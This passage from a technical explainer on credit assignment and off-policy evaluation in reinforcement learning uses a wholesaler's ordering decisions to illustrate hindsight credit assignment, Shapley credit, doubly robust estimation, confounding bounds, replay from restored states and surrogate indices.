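averaged over rollouts. The full formula also adds up all later rewards, with discounting, and includes the action's immediate reward.

The buyer in the example places a full order 80 percent of the time and a short order otherwise. Suppose the wholesaler loses its restaurant accounts in 10 percent of quarters after a full order and 60 percent after a short one, and each loss costs 1,000. It then loses the accounts in 20 percent of all quarters, and 60 percent of those losses follow a short order. The ratio is therefore 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the short order and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for the full one. Subtracting 1 from each ratio and multiplying by −1,000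 gives the credit for a loss, which is −2,000 for the short order and +500 for the full order. Averaged over all quarters, these become −400 and +100, the true advantages in the buyer's example.

One rollout updates the estimates for both orders, including the one the buyer did not place. A frost is equally likely after either order, so its ratio is 1 and any reward that depends only on the frost does not affect the difference between the two estimates. Unlike the weights in an eligibility trace, these weights do not depend on the time between the order and the reward.

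Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a version in which the outcome is the return itself and the credit is (1 − π/h) times the return. Both versions are special cases of Mesnard and colleagues' corrected baseline, where Φ is either a future situation or the return. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described hindsight credit assignment as largely theoretical at the time, since researchers had demonstrated it only on very simple problems.

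How well the method works depends on how much the description of the outcome contains. If the description is too detailed, it reveals the action. For example, if the record of day 90 includes the invoice from week 1, then after a short order h is 1 for the short order and 0 for the full one, so the ratios are 5 and 0. A final profit of 3,000 then counts as +12,000 for the short order and −3,000 for the full order. These figures average out correctly over many quarters, but the method has become REINFORCE without a baseline, so they again include all the noise from the frost.

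The version based on returns fails in the same way on the earlier example, 2a + M. Each of the four possible returns (12, −8, 10 and −10) identifies the decision, so h is always 1 for the choice actually made, and the credit is half the return, which still includes M. The average credits are also wrong, at +1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, because the formula requires every action to remain possible given the return.

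A description with too little detail leaves out the decision's effect. For example, a record that contains only "the quarter ended" is equally likely after every order, so every ratio is 1 and no decision gets any credit.

Errors in h also distort the ratio π/h, which doubles if the network estimates h as 0.01 when its true value is 0.02. Mesnard and colleagues tested both versions against their own method. In the easy Key-to-Door task, which ordinary actor-critic learning solved, both had trouble opening the door and even collecting the apples. Both methods learned almost nothing on the hard tasks in the mixed episodes. HCAPO, a method for language-model agents, also builds on the hindsight ratio.

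### COCOA: describing only what matters to the reward

Meulemans and colleagues proposed COCOA, short for counterfactual contribution analysis, in 2023. It keeps the ratio but lets the designer choose how to describe the outcome. As Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) set out in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, its *contribution coefficient* is

```
w(s, a, u)  =  P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1
```

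where u is an encoding of a future step. The encoding can be the whole situation, which gives hindsight credit assignment again, but it is typically the reward, and it can also be something a network has learned.

In the buyer's example, let u be the charge of 1,000 for losing the accounts. The coefficients are 2 for the short order and −0.5 for the full one, and the invoice from week 1 no longer matters. They give the right average credit if the action gives no further information about the reward once u is known. This is always true when the reward is used as its own encoding, but it is true of "accounts lost" only if the order affects profit solely through whether the accounts are lost.

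A reward that mixes skill with luck can still be too detailed an encoding. When the reward is 2a + M, a reward of 12 is possible only after a choice of 1, so COCOA with the reward as its encoding does not remove M. COCOA would remove M if 2a and M arrived as separate rewards, because the coefficient for M would then be 0. If the reward is a single profit figure at the end of a quarter, the designer would need to split it or use a coarser encoding.

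Li and colleagues object more generally that hindsight methods evaluate one action in isolation and don't account for how its effect depends on the actions that follow.

### Credit when decisions depend on each other

*Difference rewards* are an idea from the study of teams. Each member's reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if that member had taken some default action:

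```
D_i = G(all decisions) − G(all decisions, with decision i replaced by a default)
```

The second term does not depend on what member i did, so if member i raises D_i, the team's result also rises. Subtracting this term also removes luck that affects both results equally. Computing it requires a simulator or a learned model, because it is a result that never happened.

Difference rewards can give too little or too much credit when two choices contribute to the same outcome. Suppose the buyer places a full order in week 1 and offers a discount in week 4, and either alone would have kept the account. Replacing just one of them changes nothing, so each gets a difference reward of 0. If both had been necessary, each would get the full value of the account, and the total would be double what the wholesaler gained.

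The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group, handles both cases. It gives each decision the average loss from replacing it, taken over every possible order of replacing the decisions one at a time. In the account example, the loss occurs when the second decision is replaced. Each decision comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets half the loss. If both decisions were necessary, the loss would occur when the first was replaced, and each would again get half.

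Li and colleagues apply this to the decisions within one rollout. Write Y for the observed return and Y_Z for the return of a rerun in which the decisions in the set Z are replaced by draws from a comparison policy. The credit of decision t is

```
f(Z) = Y − Y_Z
φ_t  = average over all orders of [ f(Z plus t) − f(Z) ]
```

where Z contains the decisions that come before t in the order. The credits always add up to the observed return minus the return with every decision replaced. During training, the comparison policy is the learner's current policy, so a decision gets credit for being better than what the policy usually does.

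The rerun starts from the same state as the recorded rollout. At each decision outside Z, it repeats the recorded action if it is still in the recorded state, and otherwise draws a new action from the current policy. When both the state and the action match the record, it also reuses the recorded reward and next state; otherwise, the simulator draws new ones. This requires a simulator whose state can be reset, which also makes restored-state replay possible.

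This rule only partly holds luck fixed. If a full order in week 1 leaves different stock in the warehouse in week 6, the state no longer matches the recorded one, and the simulator draws the weather again. The frost stays in the rerun only if the simulator fixed the quarter's weather in the starting state or if the rerun returns to the recorded state before the frost. Li and colleagues say their method excludes noise that is correlated across steps.

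Data alone cannot determine what "the same luck" means. Mesnard and colleagues illustrate this with a coin game from Judea Pearl. In one version, the player wins by guessing the toss correctly. In another, the player wins whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. Either guess wins half the time in both versions, so a record of guesses and wins cannot distinguish them. But the opposite guess would always have changed the result in the first version and never in the second. Mesnard and colleagues argue that assuming the wrong version does no harm when the aim is a policy that does well on average, because each guess has the same average effect in both.

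With 100 decisions there are about 10³⁰ possible sets Z, so Li and colleagues sample them, favouring very small and very large sets. Each rerun helps estimate the credit of every decision, but even one rerun per rollout doubles the number of simulated steps.

### A 100-step test of skill and luck

Li and colleagues built a task called SkillLuck to test whether a method can separate the effect of a choice from luck. The first of 100 actions chooses a branch. On the skill branch, the reward is 1 if the final action is correct and 0 if not, and the actions in between have no effect. On the luck branch, a coin toss at the second step decides the reward, regardless of what the agent does later. Once an agent has learned the correct final action, its expected reward is 1 on the skill branch and 0.5 on the luck branch, apart from slight discounting.

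Every reward also contains random noise. The comparison covered PPO, REINFORCE and eight credit assignment methods, including RUDDER, synthetic returns, COCOA, counterfactual credit assignment and both versions of hindsight credit assignment. Each method had 50 separate runs of 3,000 episodes, and a run succeeded when the policy's probability of choosing correctly stayed above 0.9 for 200 episodes in a row.

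The ranking depended on the noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise in each reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Several older methods matched or beat the Shapley method; hindsight credit assignment failed |
| 3 | The Shapley method did better than all the others; PPO and REINFORCE failed |

Without noise, the Shapley method fell slightly short because it estimated credit with only one rerun. Hindsight credit assignment failed because both branches end with the same observation, so the outcome description held too little information to tell them apart.

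A noise level of 3 is severe because it gives the return over 100 rewards a standard deviation of about 30, while the right branch is worth only 0.5 more. A plain comparison of returns would need about 28,800 episodes on each branch for that difference to reach twice its standard error, so it is unsurprising that REINFORCE failed within 3,000 episodes.

Li and colleagues attribute their method's success to noise that cancels between the record and the rerun. This cancellation explains why the irrelevant middle actions get little false credit, since the rerun returns to the recorded state after each of them. It explains less about the first action, because when a rerun switches branches, the printed rule draws new noise for every later reward and none of that noise cancels.

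The paper also states that using each decision's own credit leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. Its proof covers only the total credit, and a two-action version of SkillLuck is a counterexample to the claim about individual credits. Suppose the policy chooses each branch half the time and the recorded rollout took the skill branch. Replacing the final action first gives it credit equal to its full advantage. Replacing the first action before it sends half the reruns to the luck branch, where the final action has no effect, so its average credit is half its advantage. The Shapley value averages these two credits, which gives the final action three quarters of its advantage. Its update is therefore in the right direction but too small.

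In a second task, the *Combinatorial Lock*, the agent must make up to 25 correct moves in a row while every step offers a smaller reward for stopping. Each run began with one successful rollout in memory. The Shapley method was the only one that still worked beyond 10 moves, but it needed a replay scheme that favours rollouts with high-credit decisions, and it did worse on the longest chains. It also used 16 reruns per rollout, and Li and colleagues report that it needed the fewest episodes but not the least simulation in total. On SkillLuck, it used only one rerun and needed at most a quarter as many episodes, so it took less simulation overall even though the rerun doubled the simulation per episode.

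Credit also depends on the comparison policy. In a small grid world where the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps, all the steps get nearly equal credit when the comparison policy moves at random, because one mistake anywhere can prevent success. When the comparison policy moves toward the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit. Picking up the key earns no immediate reward, but it gets about as much credit as opening the door in both cases. For the buyer, the credit for a full order would depend on whether the comparison is with an order chosen at random, last year's policy or the current one.

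All of these tests use problems with at most a few hundred states, and Li and colleagues leave Atari games and simulated robots to future work. A wholesaler without a simulator cannot rerun week 1 and has only the records of what it did.

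## Judging untried choices from records of past decisions

Suppose the wholesaler has years of records from its old buyer and wants to know how a new ordering policy would have performed. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating one policy's return from data collected under another. The policy that produced the records is the *behaviour policy*, and the one being evaluated is the *target policy*.

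### Weighting the old records

*Importance weighting* counts each old rollout according to how much more likely the target policy was to produce it. With π₀ for the behaviour policy and π₁ for the target policy, the ratio for one decision and the estimate from the whole record are

```
ρ_t = π₁(a_t | s_t) / π₀(a_t | s_t)

estimate = average over rollouts of  ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T · R
```

The probabilities of frosts and restaurant orders cancel out of the weights because they are the same under both policies. In the earlier example, the old buyer placed a full order 80 percent of the time, and full orders led to an average profit of 5,100. If the target policy always places a full order, the full-order quarters get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the short-order quarters get a weight of 0. On average, the estimate is 0.8 × 1.25 × 5,100 = 5,100, the correct value.

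*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes two refinements. *Step-wise* weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios of the decisions before it, since later decisions cannot have affected it. This helps a shop that books profit every day but makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rollouts, so the estimate cannot fall outside the range of returns in the records. This introduces a bias that disappears as the data grow, but it usually reduces the variance considerably.

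### Why long sequences defeat the weights

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with a coin toss and the new one picks the first action 90 percent of the time. Each ratio is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, with equal probability. The average ratio is 1, but the average squared ratio is

```
0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64
```

The ratios multiply over 20 decisions, so the mean squared weight is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of old rollouts by this figure gives the number of new-policy rollouts that would be equally informative, so 20,000 old rollouts are about as informative as one rollout from the new policy.

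The new policy picks the first action at least 17 times in 20 in 87 percent of its rollouts, whereas choosing by coin flip does so in only about one rollout in 776. Such records therefore carry 87 percent of the total weight on average, but a set of 200 records probably contains none of them. If returns are positive, the estimate will usually be far too low. It is still unbiased, because an occasional set contains a rollout with an enormous weight and gives an estimate that is far too high.

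*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem the *curse of horizon*. For 90 daily decisions of the same kind, the mean squared weight is about 2 × 10¹⁹. Small policy changes are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy picks the first action 60 percent of the time, the mean squared weight is 1.04 for one decision, 2.2 for 20 and 34 for 90.

### Combining a model with the weights

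Another approach is to fit a model of the business to the records and run the new policy in it. *Fitted Q evaluation* leaves out the business model and learns Q̂(s, a), a prediction of the return after action a in situation s. It repeatedly fits Q̂ to the target

```
r_t + γ · Σ_a π₁(a | s_(t+1)) · Q̂(s_(t+1), a)
```

This is the temporal-difference target, but averaged over the new policy's next action instead of using the old policy's. The variance is low because there is no product of ratios. But if the model omits how restaurants react to short deliveries, it will underestimate the cost of short orders, however many quarters of data it learns from. Jiang and Li warn that such bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

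A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct its errors. For one decision it is

```
estimate = V̂(s) + ρ · (R − Q̂(s, a))
```

where V̂(s) is Q̂ averaged over the target policy's actions. For a sequence, Jiang and Li apply the same correction backward from the last step:

```
D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · (r_t + γ·D_(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)),   with D_(T+1) = 0
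```

The estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. Suppose the model predicts 5,000 for a full order instead of the true 5,100, or someone wrongly believes that the old buyer ordered at random and uses a weight of 2 instead of 1.25. The average estimates for always placing a full order are:

| | Correct weight | Wrong weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 5,100 | 8,160 |
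| Doubly robust, correct model | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Doubly robust, wrong model | 5,100 | 5,160 |

The method also reduces variance, because the weights multiply only the model's errors. If profit has a standard deviation of 3,000 from causes other than the order, weighting alone gives a single-quarter estimate with a standard deviation of about 4,200. A perfect model reduces this to about 3,350. The remaining variation comes from frosts and other chance events, which the correction does not remove.

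Jiang and Li fit the model on half of the rollouts, apply the correction to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This keeps the model from fitting the noise it is supposed to correct. They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with 100 steps per rollout. At the best split of the data between fitting and correction, their method was more accurate than either kind of weighting for all four target policies. On a sailing problem, weighted importance sampling did as well in two of the four comparisons.

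Jiang and Li also let a program replace a random policy in Mountain Car only when the lower end of the confidence interval for the new policy's value was above the random policy's value. The program accepted better policies with doubly robust estimates than with importance weighting. When they deliberately offered it bad policies, it was about equally safe with both methods at 5,000 rollouts.

### Ways around the horizon

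Doubly robust estimation does not remove the curse of horizon. Jiang and Li proved a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate when the reward comes at the end and the designer assumes nothing about which histories are equivalent. A chance event after t decisions contributes its own variance to this limit, multiplied by the mean squared weight of those t decisions. If a frost strikes after 20 decisions of the coin-toss kind, the variance of each rollout's estimate is at least 20,000 times the variance the frost causes in the reward. Even with a perfect Q̂, a doubly robust estimate only reaches the limit.

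Further progress therefore requires further assumptions. Liu and colleagues assume that the recorded situation contains everything that affects what happens next. They can then weight situations instead of whole rollouts:

```
average reward per step = average over recorded steps of  w(s) · ρ · r

w(s) = how often the target policy visits s / how often the behaviour policy does
```

The paper's example is a ring of positions where the old policy usually steps clockwise and the new one usually steps counterclockwise. In the long run, both policies visit every position equally often, so w is 1 everywhere and each reward needs only one action-probability ratio, however long the rollout.

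In other problems the learner has to estimate w. Liu and colleagues use the fact that visits must balance, which means that for every situation s′, the average of w(s) · ρ over the recorded steps that lead into s′ must equal w(s′). They train w against a second function that finds situations where the two differ. The method also requires the old policy to have visited every situation that the new one would visit.

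For the wholesaler, the situation would have to include the restaurants' goodwill as well as stock and cash. Using the whole history as the situation also makes the assumption true, but w(s) is then the product of all earlier ratios, so the problem returns. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that even the exact w does not always reduce the variance. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines w with a value function, so the estimate is accurate if either one is.

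Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found that none was best overall. Every method was less accurate on long rollouts, especially those that use importance weights. Fitted Q evaluation was the best choice with little data. Methods that combine a model with weights did better when the model could not represent the environment. When the old policy's probabilities were unknown and hard to estimate, simple regression methods did better than methods that used weights, with or without a model. A wholesaler with a few dozen quarters of data and no record of how likely its buyer was to place each order would therefore probably start with regression, though it could not measure the resulting bias.

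### When the records omit a cause

Now suppose the wholesaler's managers decide each quarter whether to offer a discount. Demand is weak in half of all quarters and strong in the other half. Managers see this and discount in 80 percent of weak quarters and 20 percent of strong ones. On average, 1,000 quarters look like this:

| | Discount: successes / quarters | No discount: successes / quarters |
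|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | 160 / 400 (40%) | 30 / 100 (30%) |
| Strong demand | 80 / 100 (80%) | 280 / 400 (70%) |
| All quarters | 240 / 500 (48%) | 310 / 500 (62%) |

A discount raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points at either level of demand. But if the records omit demand, which is the confounder, they contain only the bottom row, and discounts appear to lower the chance of success by 14 points, from 62 to 48 percent. A doubly robust estimate gives the same wrong answer because its model and its weights both omit demand. More records would make the two percentages more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

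If the records include demand, the same weighting works. For a policy of always discounting, each discounted quarter gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 when demand is weak and 1/0.2 = 5 when it is strong. The weighted successes are 160 × 1.25 + 80 × 5 = 600 in 1,000 quarters, or 60 percent. For a policy of never discounting, the weighted successes are 30 × 5 + 280 × 1.25 = 500, or 50 percent.

This correction depends on two conditions. *Exchangeability* means that among quarters with the same recorded situation, the action taken is independent of how the quarter would have turned out under each action. Writing R¹ and R⁰ for the results with and without a discount, A for the action and s for the recorded situation, the condition is

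```
(R¹, R⁰)  independent of  A,  given s
```

*Positivity* means that in every recorded situation, the old policy had some chance of taking each action being compared. If managers had discounted in every weak quarter, nobody could tell from the records how a weak quarter goes without a discount, even if the records included demand.

Adding detail to the recorded situation makes exchangeability more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy, because fewer quarters match. A program that chooses at random, with probabilities that depend only on what it logs, satisfies exchangeability by design. But Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that even automated policies at technology firms depend on unlogged information, so companies cannot assume their automated systems satisfy it. Hidden demand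 can also distort a surrogate index, which predicts a late result from early measurements.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

When demand is missing from the records, the wholesaler can still ask how strong such a factor would have to be to overturn the apparent harm from discounts. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a limit Γ on how much a hidden factor u can change the odds of an action:

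```
1/Γ  ≤  [odds of a given s and u] / [odds of a given s]  ≤  Γ

odds = probability / (1 − probability)
```

In the example, managers discount half the time overall, so the odds are 1. They are 4 when demand is weak and 1/4 when it is strong, so the true Γ is 4. This limits the weights as well. If p is the overall probability of the action, the correct weight for a record lies between

```
1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ     and     1 + Γ · (1/p − 1)
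```

Kallus and Zhou print the two limits on the weight the wrong way round. With p = 0.5 and Γ = 4, the weight lies between 1.25 and 5. Giving every discounted success the smallest weight yields the worst case for always discounting, 0.5 × 0.48 × 1.25 = 30 percent, and the best case is 67.5 percent. For never discounting, the range is about 39 to 76 percent. The true values of 60 and 50 percent lie within these ranges, but the ranges overlap so much that a discount could have a positive or negative effect.

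The smallest Γ that allows an effect of zero is about 1.37. Suppose 45 percent of quarters would fail and the rest would succeed, whatever the managers did. If managers discounted in 58 percent of the failing quarters and 44 percent of the others, the records would again show success rates of 48 percent with discounts and 62 percent without, even though discounts had no effect. The wholesaler can judge whether its managers knew enough about the market to produce that gap in discounting.

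Small errors in the weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. If a hidden factor raises each ratio by 10 percent, the weight for 20 decisions is wrong by a factor of 6.7. Namkoong and colleagues show that even slight confounding at every decision can cause a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They therefore developed bounds for cases where only one decision is confounded.

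Namkoong and colleagues' main example compares two policies for treating sepsis that differ only in whether they start antibiotics when the patient arrives. An undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and also affect survival, but it is often missing from the hospital's records. They assume that after the first decision, doctors follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations, their bounds stayed informative at meaningful levels of confounding, while even slight confounding made a simpler bound too wide to be useful.

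Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every decision in an infinite sequence, but they assume that past actions don't influence the hidden factor. This assumption fails when the hidden factor is restaurants' goodwill, which earlier short deliveries reduce. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) gives bounds for hidden factors that take a fresh random value each period. When hidden factors persist over time, existing methods produce extremely wide bounds, according to the paper.

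### Recovering a hidden cause from two rough measurements

*Proximal* methods use two imperfect signs of the hidden factor to estimate the effect itself. Suppose the wholesaler has no record of demand but has a trade survey from before the quarter and a count of cars at the market. Each correctly shows whether demand is weak or strong 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent of each other and of everything else. The survey is related to success only through demand and the managers' decision, and a discount does not change the number of cars.

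Treating the car count as if it were demand does not work. Weighting the records by car count gives success rates of about 51 percent with discounts and 59 percent without, which still has the wrong sign. The proximal solution is to find a *bridge function* h(w, a) of the car count w and the action a whose average matches the success rate at each survey result z:

```
average of h(W, a) given z and a  =  success rate given z and a
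```

The discounted quarters provide two equations:

| Survey | Quarters with many cars | Successful quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | 50% | 60% |
| Weak demand | 23.5% | 42.4% |

The solution is h = 0.933 when there are many cars and 0.267 when there are few. Each case occurs in half of all quarters, so always discounting succeeds in (0.933 + 0.267)/2 = 60 percent of quarters, which is correct. The same calculation for quarters without a discount gives 50 percent.

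*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. It uses outcome bridge functions in place of Q̂ and action bridge functions in place of the inverse probabilities in importance weights, then combines them with a formula similar to the doubly robust one.

Suitable measurements are hard to find. If the car count were unrelated to demand, no function of it could average 40 percent in weak quarters and 80 percent in strong ones, so no bridge would exist. If the survey were unrelated to demand, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still has to assume that bridge functions exist and that the measurements satisfy a completeness condition that rules out the second problem. The wholesaler would also have to know from experience that discounts don't bring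 more cars to the market.

### Rerunning from an exact earlier state

A simulator that can return to an earlier state avoids these conditions. In *restored-state replay*, the designer saves the simulator's state at some point, such as the first morning of the quarter, and simulates a full order, then restores the state and simulates a short order. Bansal and colleagues used restored states to train a model on SMB Bench.

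Zhang sets out what this comparison measures. For an action a and a reference action a′, it is

```
Δ = average of [ R after a − R after a′ ],
    both from the same restored state and under the same later conditions
```

Zhang's first proposition gives the conditions under which the average difference between paired runs is an unbiased estimate of Δ. The restored state must include everything that affects the result, and both actions must be possible in it. After the action, the two runs must also follow the same policy, end at the same time, use the same grading and follow the same rules for random events. A hidden cause such as demand then does not bias the estimate, because it is the same in both runs even if nobody recorded it.

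The two runs can also share the same random frost. This doesn't change Δ but can make the estimate far more precise, as a baseline that includes luck does.

Δ applies only to one set of later conditions. An order that is too small does little harm if the later policy makes an emergency purchase the next day, but much more if that policy keeps ordering too little. A claim about the order's credit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the later policy and the reference action.

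Zhang's second proposition is that a learner with only the text history, the action and the result may be unable to tell even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. The festival example in the first section is the proof. Of 42 papers on credit assignment for language models that Zhang audited in full, only 10 propose a mechanism for handling hidden state.

From these results Zhang derives four tiers of evidence:

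| Tier | What supports the claim | Example for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Restored-interventional | Reruns from the same restored state | Profit after full and short orders from one saved morning |
| Observational-causal | Records, plus exchangeability and positivity | Weighted success rates from records that include demand |
| Model-relative counterfactual | Results from a learned model | A fitted business model's profit with each order |
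| Predictive or proxy | A score related to the result | A critic's lower forecast after a short order |

Zhang accepts that evidence from any tier can be useful for training but argues that a claim should not go beyond its tier.

### Why a transcript does not restore the state

A common shortcut for rerunning a language model is to feed it the text so far and let it continue. Rerunning an agent also requires a saved copy of its environment. A transcript of the buyer's first six weeks, for example, does not restore the warehouse stock or the restaurants' goodwill.

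Even when the task consists only of text, feeding that text back to a language model does not exactly restore the model's state. As the model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a *key-value cache*. When it processes the same text as a new prompt, it groups the calculations differently, and rounding makes the results slightly different. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer can then diverge. The text also does not record the state of the random-number generator used to select tokens.

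Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect using school-level mathematics problems. At points where a model had been nearly undecided between two tokens, he had it complete the solution several times with each token and took the difference in success rates as the chosen token's credit. He did this from the original cache, repeated it to measure ordinary noise, and then did it again after clearing the cache and feeding the text back in, using the same random seeds all three times.

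In the main test, with four completions per token, feeding the text back changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative at 33.8 percent of the 636 points where any pass found a difference. The identical repeat did so at 15.1 percent. Most of these changes were between zero and a small positive or negative value, and only 3.9 percent of the points switched from positive to negative or the reverse. Across six test set-ups, feeding the text back added between 14 and 28 percentage points to the rate of disagreement. Matteson's stricter count, which includes only points where the original pass found a difference, reduces the increase in the main test to 11.7 percentage points.

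The errors were consistent with an average of zero, so they largely cancel out in methods that average over many tokens. They matter more for methods that select a few "critical" tokens. In the main test, 68 percent of the tokens selected either originally or after feeding the text back were selected both times, compared with 84 percent for the identical repeat.

When Matteson switched to software that does the arithmetic in the same order regardless of grouping, no disagreement remained at the 395 points he tested. He recommends using such software or, where it is unavailable, continuing from the original cache. He discloses a conflict of interest because he develops a tool for saving a model's state, but the experiments did not use that tool.

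## Using early measurements to predict late outcomes

A wholesaler can run an experiment by making an offer to a randomly chosen half of its restaurants. Random assignment removes confounding, but the wholesaler must still wait for the annual result. Many firms avoid the wait by judging the experiment on an early measurement such as first-month profit. A *surrogate index* combines several early measurements and weights them by how well they predicted the late result in the past.

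### How the index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data. The experiment contains the treatment and the early measurements but not yet the late outcome. Older records contain the early measurements and the late outcome but not the treatment. With Y for the late outcome, S for the early measurements and X for facts from before the experiment, such as a restaurant's size, the method is

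```
index(s, x) = average of Y, given S = s and X = x, in the older records

estimated effect = average index of treated group − average index of control group
```

Suppose the wholesaler guarantees complete deliveries for one month to a random half of the restaurants, and makes expensive emergency purchases to keep that guarantee. It wants to know the effect on annual profit per restaurant. In the older records, each extra dollar of weekly profit in the first month predicts $30 more annual profit, and each extra percentage point of complete deliveries predicts $90 more.

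| First-month measurement | Guarantee | No guarantee | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly profit | $40 | $50 | −10 | 30 | −$300 |
| Complete deliveries | 96% | 90% | +6 | 90 | +$540 |

The estimated effect is +$240 a year. First-month profit alone would have counted against the guarantee.

This estimate is correct under three assumptions. Write W for the treatment, Y(1) and Y(0) for the outcome with and without it, and P for the data set a restaurant belongs to:

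```
Unconfounded treatment:  Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)  independent of  W,  given X, in the experiment
Surrogacy:               Y  independent of  W,  given S and X, in the experiment
Comparability:           Y  independent of  P,  given S and X
```

Random assignment ensures that treatment is unconfounded. *Surrogacy* means that once the wholesaler knows a restaurant's first-month profit and deliveries, also knowing whether the restaurant had the guarantee would not improve the prediction of its annual profit. *Comparability* means that the early measurements predict annual profit in the experiment just as they did in the older records. The older records must also include restaurants with early measurements like those in the experiment.

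Surrogacy lets the wholesaler ignore the treatment when it predicts Y from S and X, and comparability lets it base that prediction on the older records. But no restaurant's record contains both the treatment and the late outcome, so the wholesaler cannot use the two data sets to test these assumptions. If either assumption fails, the calculation still gives the guarantee's effect on the index, but not its effect on annual profit.

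The index can give a more precise estimate than waiting for the year's actual results, but only if surrogacy holds. It replaces each restaurant's actual result with an average over similar restaurants, which removes much of the noise from later frosts and closures.

### Nine years of results from six quarters

Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside placed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over the next 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

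Athey and colleagues tested whether the index could have produced that figure sooner. They hid the late outcomes in Riverside. For the older records, they used data on 13,725 people from three other Californian sites and hid who had been in the programme there. The early measurements were employment, earnings and welfare receipt. For comparison, they also forecast the nine-year effect using the average effect so far.

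| Quarters of data | Surrogate index | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

The plain average was too high because the programme's benefit was large at first and then faded. The nine-year effect on quarterly earnings was $249, which the six-quarter index estimated at $239 and the plain average at $327. For employment, the index's standard error at six quarters was 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year estimate, although the paper's abstract reports a 35 percent reduction.

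An analyst at the time would not have known that six quarters were enough. After three quarters, the index's estimate was 4.2 points with a standard error of only 0.4, and nothing in the available data showed that the estimate was too low.

Athey and colleagues then restored the hidden data and tested the assumptions. After controlling for six quarters of measurements, being in the programme predicted only 0.4 points of further difference in employment, with a standard error of 0.8, which is consistent with surrogacy. Comparability failed, because employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere among people with the same early record. If this gap is the same for everyone, it cancels when the treated group is compared with the control group, but it would bias the estimate if it varied with early employment.

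The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without the comparability assumption, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points.

More measurements can help when each is noisy. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalyzes GAIN and reports that an index came closer to the true effect with 32 quarters of data than with 16, and closer still when it included earnings and welfare receipt as well as employment.

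### Choosing who gets a discount

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) shows that the index leads to the best policy if it gets the sign of the effect right for every type of customer, even if it gets the size wrong. For example, if the index predicts an effect of +$240 for a restaurant and the true effect is +$50, the wholesaler still makes the right choice. Where the sign is wrong, the loss equals the size of the true effect.

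They tested the method on about 45,000 digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*. In August 2018, 806 of them received a price cut from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Subscribers who seemed likelier to cancel had a higher chance of getting it, but the researchers knew each person's probability and could correct for it with a doubly robust estimate. The index predicted 18-month revenue from early revenue and the number of articles each subscriber read in different sections. Once the 18 months had passed, Yang and colleagues used actual revenue to evaluate the policies:

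| Policy learned from | Value in actual 18-month revenue |
|---|---|
| Revenue over the first 1 to 6 months | No detectable gain over discounting nobody |
| Index from the first month | No detectable gain over discounting nobody |
| Index from the first 2 to 6 months | Significantly better than discounting nobody |
| Index from the first 6 months, compared with a policy learned from actual 18-month revenue | $8 less per subscriber (95% interval: $24 less to $5 more) |

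Early revenue is probably a poor guide because the discount costs about $15.50 per subscriber within eight weeks, while a subscriber who stays pays for years. The one-month index had no data from after the discount ended.

The six-month index and the actual revenue led to the same choice for 72 percent of subscribers. The interval includes losses of up to $24 per subscriber, so a very large loss is unlikely, but the test does not show that the policies are equally good. Yang and colleagues also report a gain of $4–5 million over three years from two experiments, but they projected that figure from the index.

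### The surrogate paradox

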